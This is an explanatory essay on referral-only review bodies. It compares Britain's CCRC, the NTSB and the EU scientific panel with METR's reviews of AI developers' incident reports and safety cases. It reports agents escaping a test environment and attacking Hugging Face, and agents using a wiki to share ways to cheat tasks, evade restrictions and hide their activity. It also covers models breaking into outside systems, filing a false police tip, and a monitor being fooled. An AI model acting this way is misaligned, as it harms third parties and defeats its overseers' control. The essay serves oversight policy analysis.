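# Independent review bodies for AI incident reports and safety cases that can refer but not decide

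## What a referral-only body is and what it would review in AI

The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) is the public body that investigates possible wrongful convictions and unfair sentences in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Applicants should normally have already lost an appeal. If the commission finds important new evidence, or an argument that no court has heard in the case, it can send the case back to an appeal court, which must hear it. Only the court can quash a conviction or reduce a sentence, according to the CCRC's account of its work.

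A referral-only body examines claims and passes its findings to someone who can act on them, such as a court, a regulator, a minister or a company, but it cannot itself overturn, approve or stop anything. The British commission is the clearest example. Similar arrangements now exist for artificial intelligence. The European Union has a scientific panel of 60 experts who can warn regulators about an AI model but cannot restrict it. Outside researchers, many of them at a nonprofit called METR, review what AI companies write about their accidents and the safety of their models. These arrangements are recent, but the commission has operated since 1997, so criminal appeals offer a much longer record of how review works when the reviewer cannot decide.

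### Why Britain moved the power to refer

Before 1997, a convicted person whose appeal had failed could only petition the Home Secretary, who was also responsible for the police, or in Northern Ireland the Secretary of State. The minister could order the court to hear the case again or recommend a pardon, but could not quash the conviction. In 1995 Parliament legislated to take this power to refer cases away from ministers, and it left the power to quash convictions with the court.

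By the CCRC's account, ministers had referred only four or five cases a year out of around 700 applications, and had not looked for grounds beyond those that applicants raised. Twelve caseworkers and the equivalent of two and a half senior officials advised the Home Secretary, according to *England*, a 2025 chapter on the country's miscarriages of justice by the legal scholar Kent Roach. None of these advisers had legal qualifications, and most saw their job as rebutting new evidence from prisoners and their supporters, according to a campaigner's history, The Justice Gap's *'Partly excellent, partly abysmal'*. Roach also cites a parliamentary committee that admitted in 1982 that a referral might depend in practice on how much pressure influential people could apply.

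In March 1991 the Birmingham Six, wrongly imprisoned for the 1974 pub bombings, were released, and the government announced a Royal Commission on Criminal Justice the same day. In 1993 the Commission recommended that a new authority take over referrals to the appeal court. It argued that a minister's control over access to the court breached the separation of powers. It also wanted a body that would look for evidence, with help from scientific advisers, because the Home Office waited for evidence to arrive.

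Some campaigners wanted a body that could do more than refer cases. The MP Chris Mullin proposed a Court of Last Resort, made up mostly of non-lawyers, which could quash a conviction without going back to the Court of Appeal. The Royal Commission rejected the idea of a body that would itself correct miscarriages of justice. There is a good case for that choice, since two bodies able to quash convictions would eventually disagree about what makes a conviction unsafe. But the choice left the decision with the Court of Appeal, which the Royal Commission knew had been part of the problem. In 1977, as Roach recounts, the court dismissed the appeal of the Guildford Four, also wrongly convicted of bombings, although other people had by then confessed. The Royal Commission urged the court to be more willing to admit new evidence and overturn convictions.

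The *Criminal Appeal Act 1995* turned this design into law. The commission may refer a conviction only if it sees a "real possibility" that the court would not uphold it. This is its referral threshold, the strength of evidence it needs before it refers a case. It must give its reasons to the court when it refers a case and to the applicant when it declines to. It may also take up a case without an application. The law treats a referral as an appeal by the convicted person, and the commission takes no side at the hearing. Few applications lead to a referral. In 2025/26, the commission received 1,841 applications and referred 45 cases to the courts, according to the CCRC's *Record number of applications to the Criminal Cases Review Commission* (2026).

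### A ladder of powers

The table lists six powers that a body can have over other people's decisions, from weakest to strongest. The British commission has only some of them.

| Power | What its holder may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | See the records, or watch the work at first hand | Election observers at a count |
| Publish | Tell the public what it found | METR, when it publishes a review of an AI company's safety claims |
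| Refer | Put a matter formally before a decision-maker | The CCRC, when it sends a conviction to the Court of Appeal |
| Compel an answer | Oblige the decision-maker to respond, sometimes by a deadline | Coroners in England and Wales, whose reports on preventing future deaths require a reply within 56 days |
| Suspend | Stop an activity while the question is open | The US Federal Aviation Administration, which grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 |
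| Overturn | Cancel or replace the decision | The Court of Appeal, when it quashes a conviction |

A referral-only body can hold any of the first four powers but neither of the last two. A body that can compel an answer still qualifies, because someone else decides what the answer says. For example, a coroner can require a hospital to reply but not to change anything.

The ladder simplifies things, since a body can hold a higher power and lack a lower one. The CCRC can force a hearing, which is about as strong a duty to respond as any referral could carry, but Roach points out that the 1995 Act severely limits what the CCRC may disclose. METR publishes a good deal, within limits it agrees with the companies, but nobody has a general duty to reply.

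The same ladder helps to separate referral-only bodies from similar institutions. A regulator enforces rules and can punish those who break them or halt what they are doing. A court hears the parties and gives a binding ruling. The CCRC does neither, though its investigators may know a case better than the judges who will rule on it. An auditor is more like a referral-only body, since it cannot stop anything either. But an auditor normally checks a whole set of accounts against a settled standard, and its job ends with a signed opinion. A referral-only body picks out the matters that seem to need action and refers them to someone who can act. METR's reviews fall near the boundary between auditing and referral. They resemble audits in form, but the standards for judging an AI company's safety argument are still being worked out, and much of the reviews' value depends on whether someone with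 power over the model acts on them.

### Incident reports, safety cases and risk reports

An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or acted outside its limits. The best-known example so far concerns an incident in July 2026, when a large number of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of a test environment and attacked the computer systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

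OpenAI says its investigation is an attempt to reconstruct what the agents did, understand why the safeguards failed and prevent a recurrence. A reviewer has to assess these three aims differently. A reviewer who can see the logs and transcripts can establish much of what the agents did. The causes are harder to establish, because several explanations may fit the same logs. A claim that new safeguards will prevent another attack is a prediction, so records of the past attack can't prove it. To make that claim convincing, the company would need something closer to a safety case.

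A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers wrote safety cases for nuclear plants and oil platforms long before anyone wrote one for a language model. A safety case covers only its stated use, because a model may be safe enough to answer customers' questions but not to run unattended on the company's own servers.

In a hypothetical case, much simpler than a real one, a developer wants to let a model work unsupervised overnight on the company's private code.

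- Claim: the model cannot send the code outside the company while it works.
- Argument: all outgoing traffic passes through a single gateway, and the gateway blocks every destination that would accept an upload.
- Evidence: the gateway's settings, and the logs of 500 trials in which staff told the model to smuggle a file out and it failed every time.

A reviewer might check all 500 logs, find them accurate and still reject the claim. The argument depends on the network having only one way out. If a forgotten backup service also connects to the internet, and the model never tried it in the trials, the conclusion does not follow from the logs. Checking the evidence and checking the argument are separate jobs that call for different skills.

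Outsiders mostly meet such claims in risk reports, which are developers' published assessments of the risks of their models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has written several. In the first, a pilot from the summer of 2025, it argued that the risk of sabotage from two of its models was "very low but not negligible", and METR (2025) reviewed the argument. The reports have since become regular and long. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts the August 2026 report at 186 pages. He had been sceptical of the exercise but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it had no obligation to reveal.

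Real reviews can also reach different conclusions about a claim and the evidence for it. Anthropic claimed in its February 2026 report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the claim but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. METR had relied partly on other sources, including its own tests of the model, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A reviewer that only reports its findings can give both conclusions in full, while a body that must approve or reject a model has little room to do so.

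### Who can act on a finding about an AI model

At the end of 2026, the company that developed an AI model usually decides whether to release, restrict or withdraw it. The same company wrote the report under review. The US federal government has largely accepted this arrangement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, published in November, notes that most of what the public knows about the technology's risks has come from the companies, and that President Trump's administration has encouraged them to police themselves.

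Models on the EU market also fall under the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. The Act allows the Commission to demand that a developer restrict a model or take it off the market. The scientific panel's relationship to the AI Office is somewhat like the CCRC's to the Court of Appeal. The Commission describes the panel as an advisory body whose members serve renewable 24-month terms and whose duties include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks. A formal, reasoned warning of this kind is called a qualified alert. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents of loss of control.

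California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office and lets the state attorney general seek penalties from those that break its rules. It does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

None of these decision-makers employs METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) to review a developer's claims, although METR has a small contract to give the AI Office technical help. According to METR, its staff study the most advanced AI agents to learn whether developers are on track to lose control of them, and work with developers to test new models and investigate incidents. Its founder, Beth Barnes, considers independent assessment of developers' safety arguments part of its role. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it makes heavy use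 of free access to their models.

METR largely depends on the companies' permission to investigate. For the Hugging Face investigation, two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI set the range of dates they could examine and could redact non-public information from what they published. OpenAI was thus both the company under review and the one best placed to act on the findings. Britain's arrangement has a slight version of the same problem, since the CCRC usually asks the Court of Appeal to reconsider a case in which an appeal has already failed. But judges don't have the financial stake in convictions that a developer has in the models it sells.

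### From intake to answer

A claim passes through five stages: intake, evidence, assessment, referral and answer. Intake is how the claim reaches the reviewers. A prisoner can apply to the CCRC without being invited, whereas METR began its recent studies of OpenAI and Anthropic at the companies' invitation. The reviewers then gather evidence. The CCRC has legal powers to obtain documents from public and private bodies, while METR depends heavily on what a developer agrees to share. During assessment, the reviewers test the account or argument against that evidence. At referral, they decide whether their findings are strong enough to pass on, and to whom.

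A referral-only body leaves the final decision to someone else. When the CCRC refers a conviction, the Court of Appeal must hear the case and rule on it. When METR criticised the February risk report, it expected Anthropic to publish a corrected version. If Anthropic had declined, METR could have done no more than say so publicly.

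## How incidents and claims reach the reviewers

A matter can reach a referral-only body in four ways. An affected person may apply, the law may require the developer to report it, the body may look for it on its own initiative, or the developer may invite the body to review it. The routes differ in who controls what reaches the body, and therefore in which matters it misses.

### Applications, and the cost of turning them away early

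The British commission relies mainly on applications from convicted people, so it can easily miss those who have given up or never heard of it. Its staff then decide which applications deserve a full investigation.

The criminologist Carolyn Hoyle, writing in *Proof* magazine, described how this second gate worked when the commission was a little over 20 years old. She and a colleague, Mai Sato, had analysed the commission's handling of 146 cases and held 90 interviews with current and former staff. The commission then received about 1,400 applications a year, too many for it to examine them all closely. It fully investigated just over half and rejected the others after minimal review. Applications have since risen to more than 1,800 a year, so the pressure to screen them has probably grown.

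Some screening is unavoidable, since an investigator who spends months on a hopeless application has less time for others. But screeners have to judge a case largely by how well the applicant presents it. Hoyle found that well-crafted applications with supporting evidence, often the work of experienced appeal lawyers, were more likely to get a full review. A prisoner without a lawyer may have an equally good case and describe it badly. The evidence that would prove it may be in a police file that only the commission can obtain, and if the commission rejects the application early, it never asks for the file.

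Mistakes at this stage are also hard to spot. At least three commissioners must agree to refer a case, but a single commissioner, on a caseworker's advice, can usually reject one. The Court of Appeal then tests every referral, whereas a rejection is reviewed only if the applicant applies again or challenges it before a judge. In a few of the cases that Hoyle studied, the court quashed a conviction after the commission had twice refused to refer it. New teams had read the same material and reached a different conclusion. These cases are too few to give an error rate, and they include only people who kept trying.

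Applications work less well for AI incidents than for criminal convictions, because prisoners know they have been convicted, while victims of AI incidents often don't know that anything has happened. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests, and neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed. New laws in California and New York create channels for the public to report incidents, but officials in both states must review developers' reports and may choose whether to review the public's.

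### What the law makes developers report

Where reporting is compulsory, legislators define what counts and the developer decides whether an event fits the definition. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that train the largest models. They have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. An event qualifies if it fits any of four descriptions:

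- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

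The first three descriptions require actual harm, and the second requires a great deal of it. Anthropic's three break-ins probably fit none of these, since no injuries have been reported. The fourth description could cover a harmless event, but only if the developer first concludes that its own model has become more dangerous. It also seems not to apply to the break-ins, because Anthropic says its models never tried to conceal what they had done.

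Outsiders can't always tell which companies the law covers, either. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but companies don't have to publish how many they used. In late January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only two developers publicly known to be above the threshold, OpenAI and xAI.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four descriptions with a much shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report after they determine that an incident has occurred, or after they learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second starting point stops a company from postponing its report by investigating without ever reaching a conclusion. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later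 ones, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU's AI Act creates two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that help to run critical infrastructure. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, as draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers who sign the code will meet the Article 55 duty. A first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

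Signatories also promise to track and document relevant information before anything goes wrong. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission reasons that early signs of an incident are scattered and easily lost or overwritten before a developer learns of it.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. In September 2026, CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* found no general duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Congressman Nathaniel Moran proposed in the House in June, would require developers to report dangerous activity to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering it, even if it had hurt nobody. The Secretary would have to notify congressional leaders of the worst cases within 48 hours. Gladewater Mirror's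 *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists triggers that include attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, and evidence that a model can speed up AI development on its own.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline for first report | Recipient | Does an independent reviewer receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority | No |
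| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | No; the scientific panel is not a named recipient |
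| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; ten for a death; two for the widest or most disruptive cases | National authorities | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Dangerous behaviour, dangerous capabilities or a security breach | Seven days | Secretary of Commerce | None in the sponsor's summary |

Under Article 73, a company may send an incomplete report first and add to it later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, which is also the source for the article's deadlines. Moran's bill takes the same approach. This is sensible because a company that must explain everything at once has a reason to wait.

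None of these rules sends reports to a reviewer outside government. California's Office of Emergency Services works somewhat like a referral-only body, since it must review developers' reports and may, but need not, pass them to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies. California and New York both exempt the reports from their public records laws. Anonymised yearly summaries will be published from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The Indian Express reported that, according to European Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had told them privately about their July incidents before making them public. The EU's scientific panel could issue a qualified alert about such an incident, but Article 55 gives it no right to receive the report.

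Safety-case claims reach officials by a similar route. Both state laws require the biggest developers to send summaries, normally every three months, of how they have assessed the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Officials can see from a summary what the company concluded, but they would need the underlying argument and evidence to judge whether the conclusion holds, and neither law requires the company to include them.

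In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed more incidents, the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published days later, with a much broader reporting trigger than California's. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also covers near-misses. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a House draft that would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government and stop states from regulating how companies develop the most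 advanced models.

### Incidents that developers find late

These deadlines all start when the developer discovers or recognises an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has none to report. Anthropic started looking on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It searched 141,006 test sessions in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents across six sessions, the earliest from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

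Anthropic's search, which relied on AI agents for speed, missed some sessions. In August, while gathering files for METR's inquiry, the company found more sessions with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained administrator access to an outside organisation's machine and viewed one person's personal information, according to SC Media.

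Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is fairly reassuring, though Claude was checking the work of other Claude models. In a separate test, Anthropic found that one set of its automated monitors would have missed the most worrying of the four incidents, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated.

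More cases became public in October. A Claude model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, who complained about the delay. Models had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes the company's view that such cases had "minimal real-world impact". That may well be right, but a 15-day deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the two months before Anthropic discovered the tip.

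It can also be hard to establish when a company discovered an incident. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, asked whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic in the test environments before 23 July, and who was responsible for reading the logs. According to the letter, Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter had not addressed the question. A reviewer would need an answer to know whether the company had been slow to detect the incident or slow to report it.

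Anthropic's record includes these incidents partly because it voluntarily searched for them and published what it found, including its own mistake. A developer that had never searched would have a cleaner record, so the number of reported incidents is a poor way to compare companies.

### Looking uninvited, and waiting for an invitation

A body that can act on its own initiative can choose which cases to review without waiting for a referral. The British commission has this power, and the closest AI equivalents so far are researchers with no official role. In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German wiki for programmers. The agents had turned it into a message board, where they shared ways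 to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and disguise what they were doing. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki incident for weeks, according to the Reuters report in NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. Four people also said that some colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation. It said that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and would not have belonged in the report on that attack. The day after the story appeared, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as messaging boards. It said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according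 to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*.

OpenAI has a point about the missing standard. California's law might have applied, since the agents were trying to hide from their developer, but only if OpenAI judged that they had materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The episode also shows a limit of review by invitation. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood investigate the Hugging Face attack, but that did not entitle them to hear about other incidents.

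People who search uninvited can find only what they have access to. Von Arx and Byrd could find the wiki because the agents wrote on a public site, but no outsider could have found messages left on OpenAI's internal servers. A government body with its own access to models can look a little further. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of a Claude model in August. But the institute found only what the model did in those tests, not what it may have done inside Anthropic.

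When reviewers work by invitation, the developer controls their access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of unpublished information. METR used this access to assess whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The full report lists 44 incidents across developers. Any such list is a minimum, because reviewers can't include incidents that nobody has found or shared with them.

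METR also let each company leave the exercise silently at any point before the company approved the use of its unpublished information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR says it offered this option partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. This was probably a reasonable compromise for a first attempt, but companies with the most to hide are the most likely to leave.

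### Deciding what to investigate

If reporting grows as these laws intend, reviewers will, like the British commission, have more cases than they can investigate. Choosing cases by severity alone would miss much of what minor incidents can show, though severity is one of the factors New York's law lists for deciding which reports to pass to other agencies. Hoefer argues that a collection of reports, including near-misses, can show which failures keep happening and which are new. The false police tip and the visa applications did little damage, but together they suggest that models will submit real forms on live government sites when they shouldn't.

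A workable triage rule could therefore ask three questions about each report.

- Severity: how much harm did the event do, or nearly do, to people outside the company?
- Novelty: have reviewers seen this behaviour, or this way past a safeguard, before?
- Recurrence: has it happened repeatedly, at several developers, or after a developer said it had fixed the problem?

Reviewers rate each answer low, medium or high. One high rating is enough for a full investigation. Two medium ratings lead to a short inquiry, in which reviewers ask for the logs. Adding up the ratings would work badly, because a failure nobody has seen before can't also have a history. Reviewers file everything else in a searchable record and reopen one filed report in 20, chosen at random, because in Britain almost nobody looks again at a rejected case unless the applicant persists.

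The table applies the rule to three invented reports.

| Invented report | Severity | Novelty | Recurrence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent misreads an address and sends 40 patients' medical records to the wrong clinic | High | Low | Low | Full investigation |
| In an internal test, an agent hides notes in image files, where later copies of it can read them after the developer wipes its memory | Low | High | Low | Full investigation |
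| An agent repeats an online order after the page times out, and the shop cancels the duplicate | Low | Low | Low | File |

The hidden notes harmed nobody, so a developer might reasonably decide that California's law did not require a report. The notes still warrant a full investigation, because they would invalidate a safety case that relies on wiping the agent's memory.

Reviewers should make these ratings themselves and be ready to change them. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' behaviour. By September, after a longer study, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

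The duplicate order could also get a full investigation if four other developers reported the same problem, because its recurrence rating would then be high. A reviewer invited by only one developer would not see the other four reports.

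## Getting the evidence, and what may be published

Reviewers who take up a case need records, most of which belong to someone else. A body that cannot decide cases can still have strong powers to obtain evidence. The CCRC can require a police force to hand over its files. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, cannot ground an aircraft, but it can compel the manufacturer to produce documents. A body's freedom to publish is separate from its powers to decide and to obtain evidence.

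### The British commission's demands for files

When the commission believes that someone in a public body holds material that may help it, section 17 of the *Criminal Appeal Act 1995* allows it to require the body to produce that material, where reasonable. The CCRC's internal policy, *Power to Obtain Material from Public Bodies (s.17)* (2025), lists police forces, prosecutors, courts, prisons, social services and the security services among the bodies covered. Under the policy, staff should request only material that may help them decide whether to refer a case. According to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the commission can also forbid a body to destroy, damage or alter material.

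For its first two decades, the commission could not require companies or private individuals to give it access to material. The *Criminal Cases Review Commission (Information) Act 2016* allowed it to ask the Crown Court to order that access. The CCRC's *Power to Obtain Material from Private Bodies and Individuals* (2025) tells staff to try for voluntary disclosure first in most cases. Holders are presumably more willing to cooperate because the commission could seek a court order.

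The Westminster Commission, an inquiry set up by an all-party group in Parliament, proposed a fixed deadline for public bodies to answer section 17 requests, with penalties for those that ignored it. In its 2021 response, the CCRC said that it used section 17 thousands of times a year and that compliance was "generally very good", but it welcomed both proposals because some bodies took unreasonably long to reply. It could go to court to obtain a private company's files but had no equivalent way to make a slow police force respond faster.

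A power to demand evidence only helps if the evidence still exists. The inquiry also wanted the Home Office to remind police forces of their duty to keep case material, and wanted courts to keep trial recordings for as long as the convicted person was in custody, instead of the five or seven years that was then the practice. AI developers may delete logs much sooner, so a review body for AI would need the power to order their preservation at least as much as the CCRC does.

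The commission publishes little of what it obtains. It treats its statements of reasons as private communications with applicants, who may publish them but very rarely do. It told the inquiry it wanted more discretion to publish its reasons. But it argued that courts, police and social services must be able to supply information in confidence, and that it need not give applicants material that is neutral or irrelevant to its decisions. The commission judges what is neutral, so an applicant's lawyer may never see a document whose importance the commission missed.

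### The accident board and its parties

*Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires the NTSB to establish the facts and probable cause of the accidents it investigates. Its investigations generally take priority over those of other federal agencies, but it must give the lead to the FBI if the Attorney General determines that a crime may have caused the accident. The board can subpoena witnesses and documents, and a federal court can enforce its subpoenas.

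The board gets much of its evidence through its party system. It invites organisations whose products, staff or activities were involved in the accident, typically the airline, the manufacturers and the unions, to supply technical experts. These experts join working groups under an NTSB investigator and help examine the wreckage, recorders and maintenance records. The board excludes lawyers and insurers. Parties may propose findings at the end, but only the board decides the probable cause. The Secretary of Transportation may likewise take part in an aircraft investigation but not in establishing the cause.

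The people who understand a machine best usually work for the company that built it. The system addresses this problem, which AI reviewers also face. But a manufacturer's engineers can steer an inquiry towards pilot error. To guard against this, the board can remove a party and still subpoena the evidence. In 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in California for releasing information about the crash without the board's approval, though Tesla said it had chosen to leave.

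The NTSB must publish a report on each accident it investigates and put it online free of charge. If a report takes more than two years, the board must explain the delay to two congressional committees and update them every 90 days until it finishes.

### The EU panel's indirect route

The EU's scientific panel cannot demand anything from a developer. It has to ask the AI Office, which may then have the Commission ask the developer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out the procedure.

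1. A panel member serving as rapporteur, the person who leads a particular task, drafts the request.
2. At least a third of the panel's members authorise it. On a panel of 60, that means 20 people.
3. The rapporteur shows that a refusal would prevent the panel from doing the task, and that the request asks for no more than the task needs.
4. The AI Office considers whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking account of trade secrets. It has two weeks from receiving a complete request. If it asks the rapporteur for more detail, the request does not count as complete until the answer arrives.
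5. If the AI Office refuses, it gives the panel its reasons. If it agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission to request the information from the developer.
6. Once the developer has replied, the AI Office can open the material to the rapporteur and the contributors on that task, normally two, for a limited time. The rapporteur must first explain how they will protect it, and the AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a risk to confidentiality or data security.

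The Commission can fine a developer that ignores its request, so this chain ends in a real power. The caution is also understandable, since a leak from any of 60 part-time experts could damage a company. But the panel has to meet a much harder test than the CCRC. The CCRC need only believe that a file may help, while the rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without documents that nobody on the panel has read.

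Restricting access to about three people causes another difficulty. A full panel needs 31 members' votes to issue a qualified alert, so at least 28 of those 31 members would be relying on what their colleagues could tell them about the documents. The panel can also hold a hearing with outside parties if three members ask for one, and the conclusions are public. Hearings may therefore be a more practical source of evidence for the panel as a whole.

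### Access by agreement

METR has no legal power to obtain evidence. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, METR said that a proper inquiry into such an incident would need outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Anthropic's study of its own incidents shows why investigators should be able to run the model. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic restarted it from various points in the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model's behaviour did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. An investigator with only the original transcript could not have run that experiment. A power modelled on section 17, which covers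 documents and other existing material, would therefore be too narrow for AI.

Anthropic announced on 9 September 2026 that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. METR would get wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with METR's investigators. The agreement was initially for eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

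If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on 4 November. METR appears to have published no findings by 5 December. Its *Updates* page listed none on 23 November, and its home page featured none on 5 December, although neither is a complete list of its work. METR published a long report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it was about the speed of the company's research and was separate from the incident investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out. The incident investigation may simply have needed an extension. Unlike the NTSB, METR has no statutory duty to explain a late report.

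In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms. METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

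Other reviewers have weaker terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and reviewers in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak.

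| Body | How it gets evidence | If it meets a refusal | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRC | Requires it from public bodies; asks the Crown Court for an order against private holders | Private holders must obey the court's order; the CCRC had no specific sanction against public bodies in 2021 | Little; its reasons go to the applicant and, if it refers the case, to the court |
| NTSB | Subpoenas, and technical help from the parties | A federal court can enforce the subpoena | A report on every accident it investigates |
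| EU scientific panel | Asks the AI Office, which may have the Commission ask the developer | The Commission can fine a developer that refuses; the panel cannot overrule the AI Office | Its opinions, without confidential business information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Works inside the company by agreement | It can describe the limits on its access in its report | Its findings, with redactions that it may dispute publicly |

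### Approving the evidence but not the report

METR's Frontier Risk Report used a different arrangement because four competing companies were contributing confidential information to the same report. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR left the rest out of the public report. As a courtesy, METR showed the companies a draft a week before publication, and it made minor edits in response. METR did not need their approval for the report itself, although some earlier agreements had required it to submit its reports for approval.

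This gave METR control of its conclusions but not of all the evidence it could publish to support them. METR acknowledged that companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and that it noted a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. Partly to stay on good terms with the companies, METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

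Secrecy also restricts what METR's staff can say elsewhere, even though they are among the people outside the companies who know most about unreleased models. METR (2026) describes a policy with six levels of confidentiality, under which staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company made it. They should avoid saying that no company has anything close to a given capability, except in official communications. They should also not confirm that they lack access to a model, because an outsider could then work out by elimination which models they do have access to.

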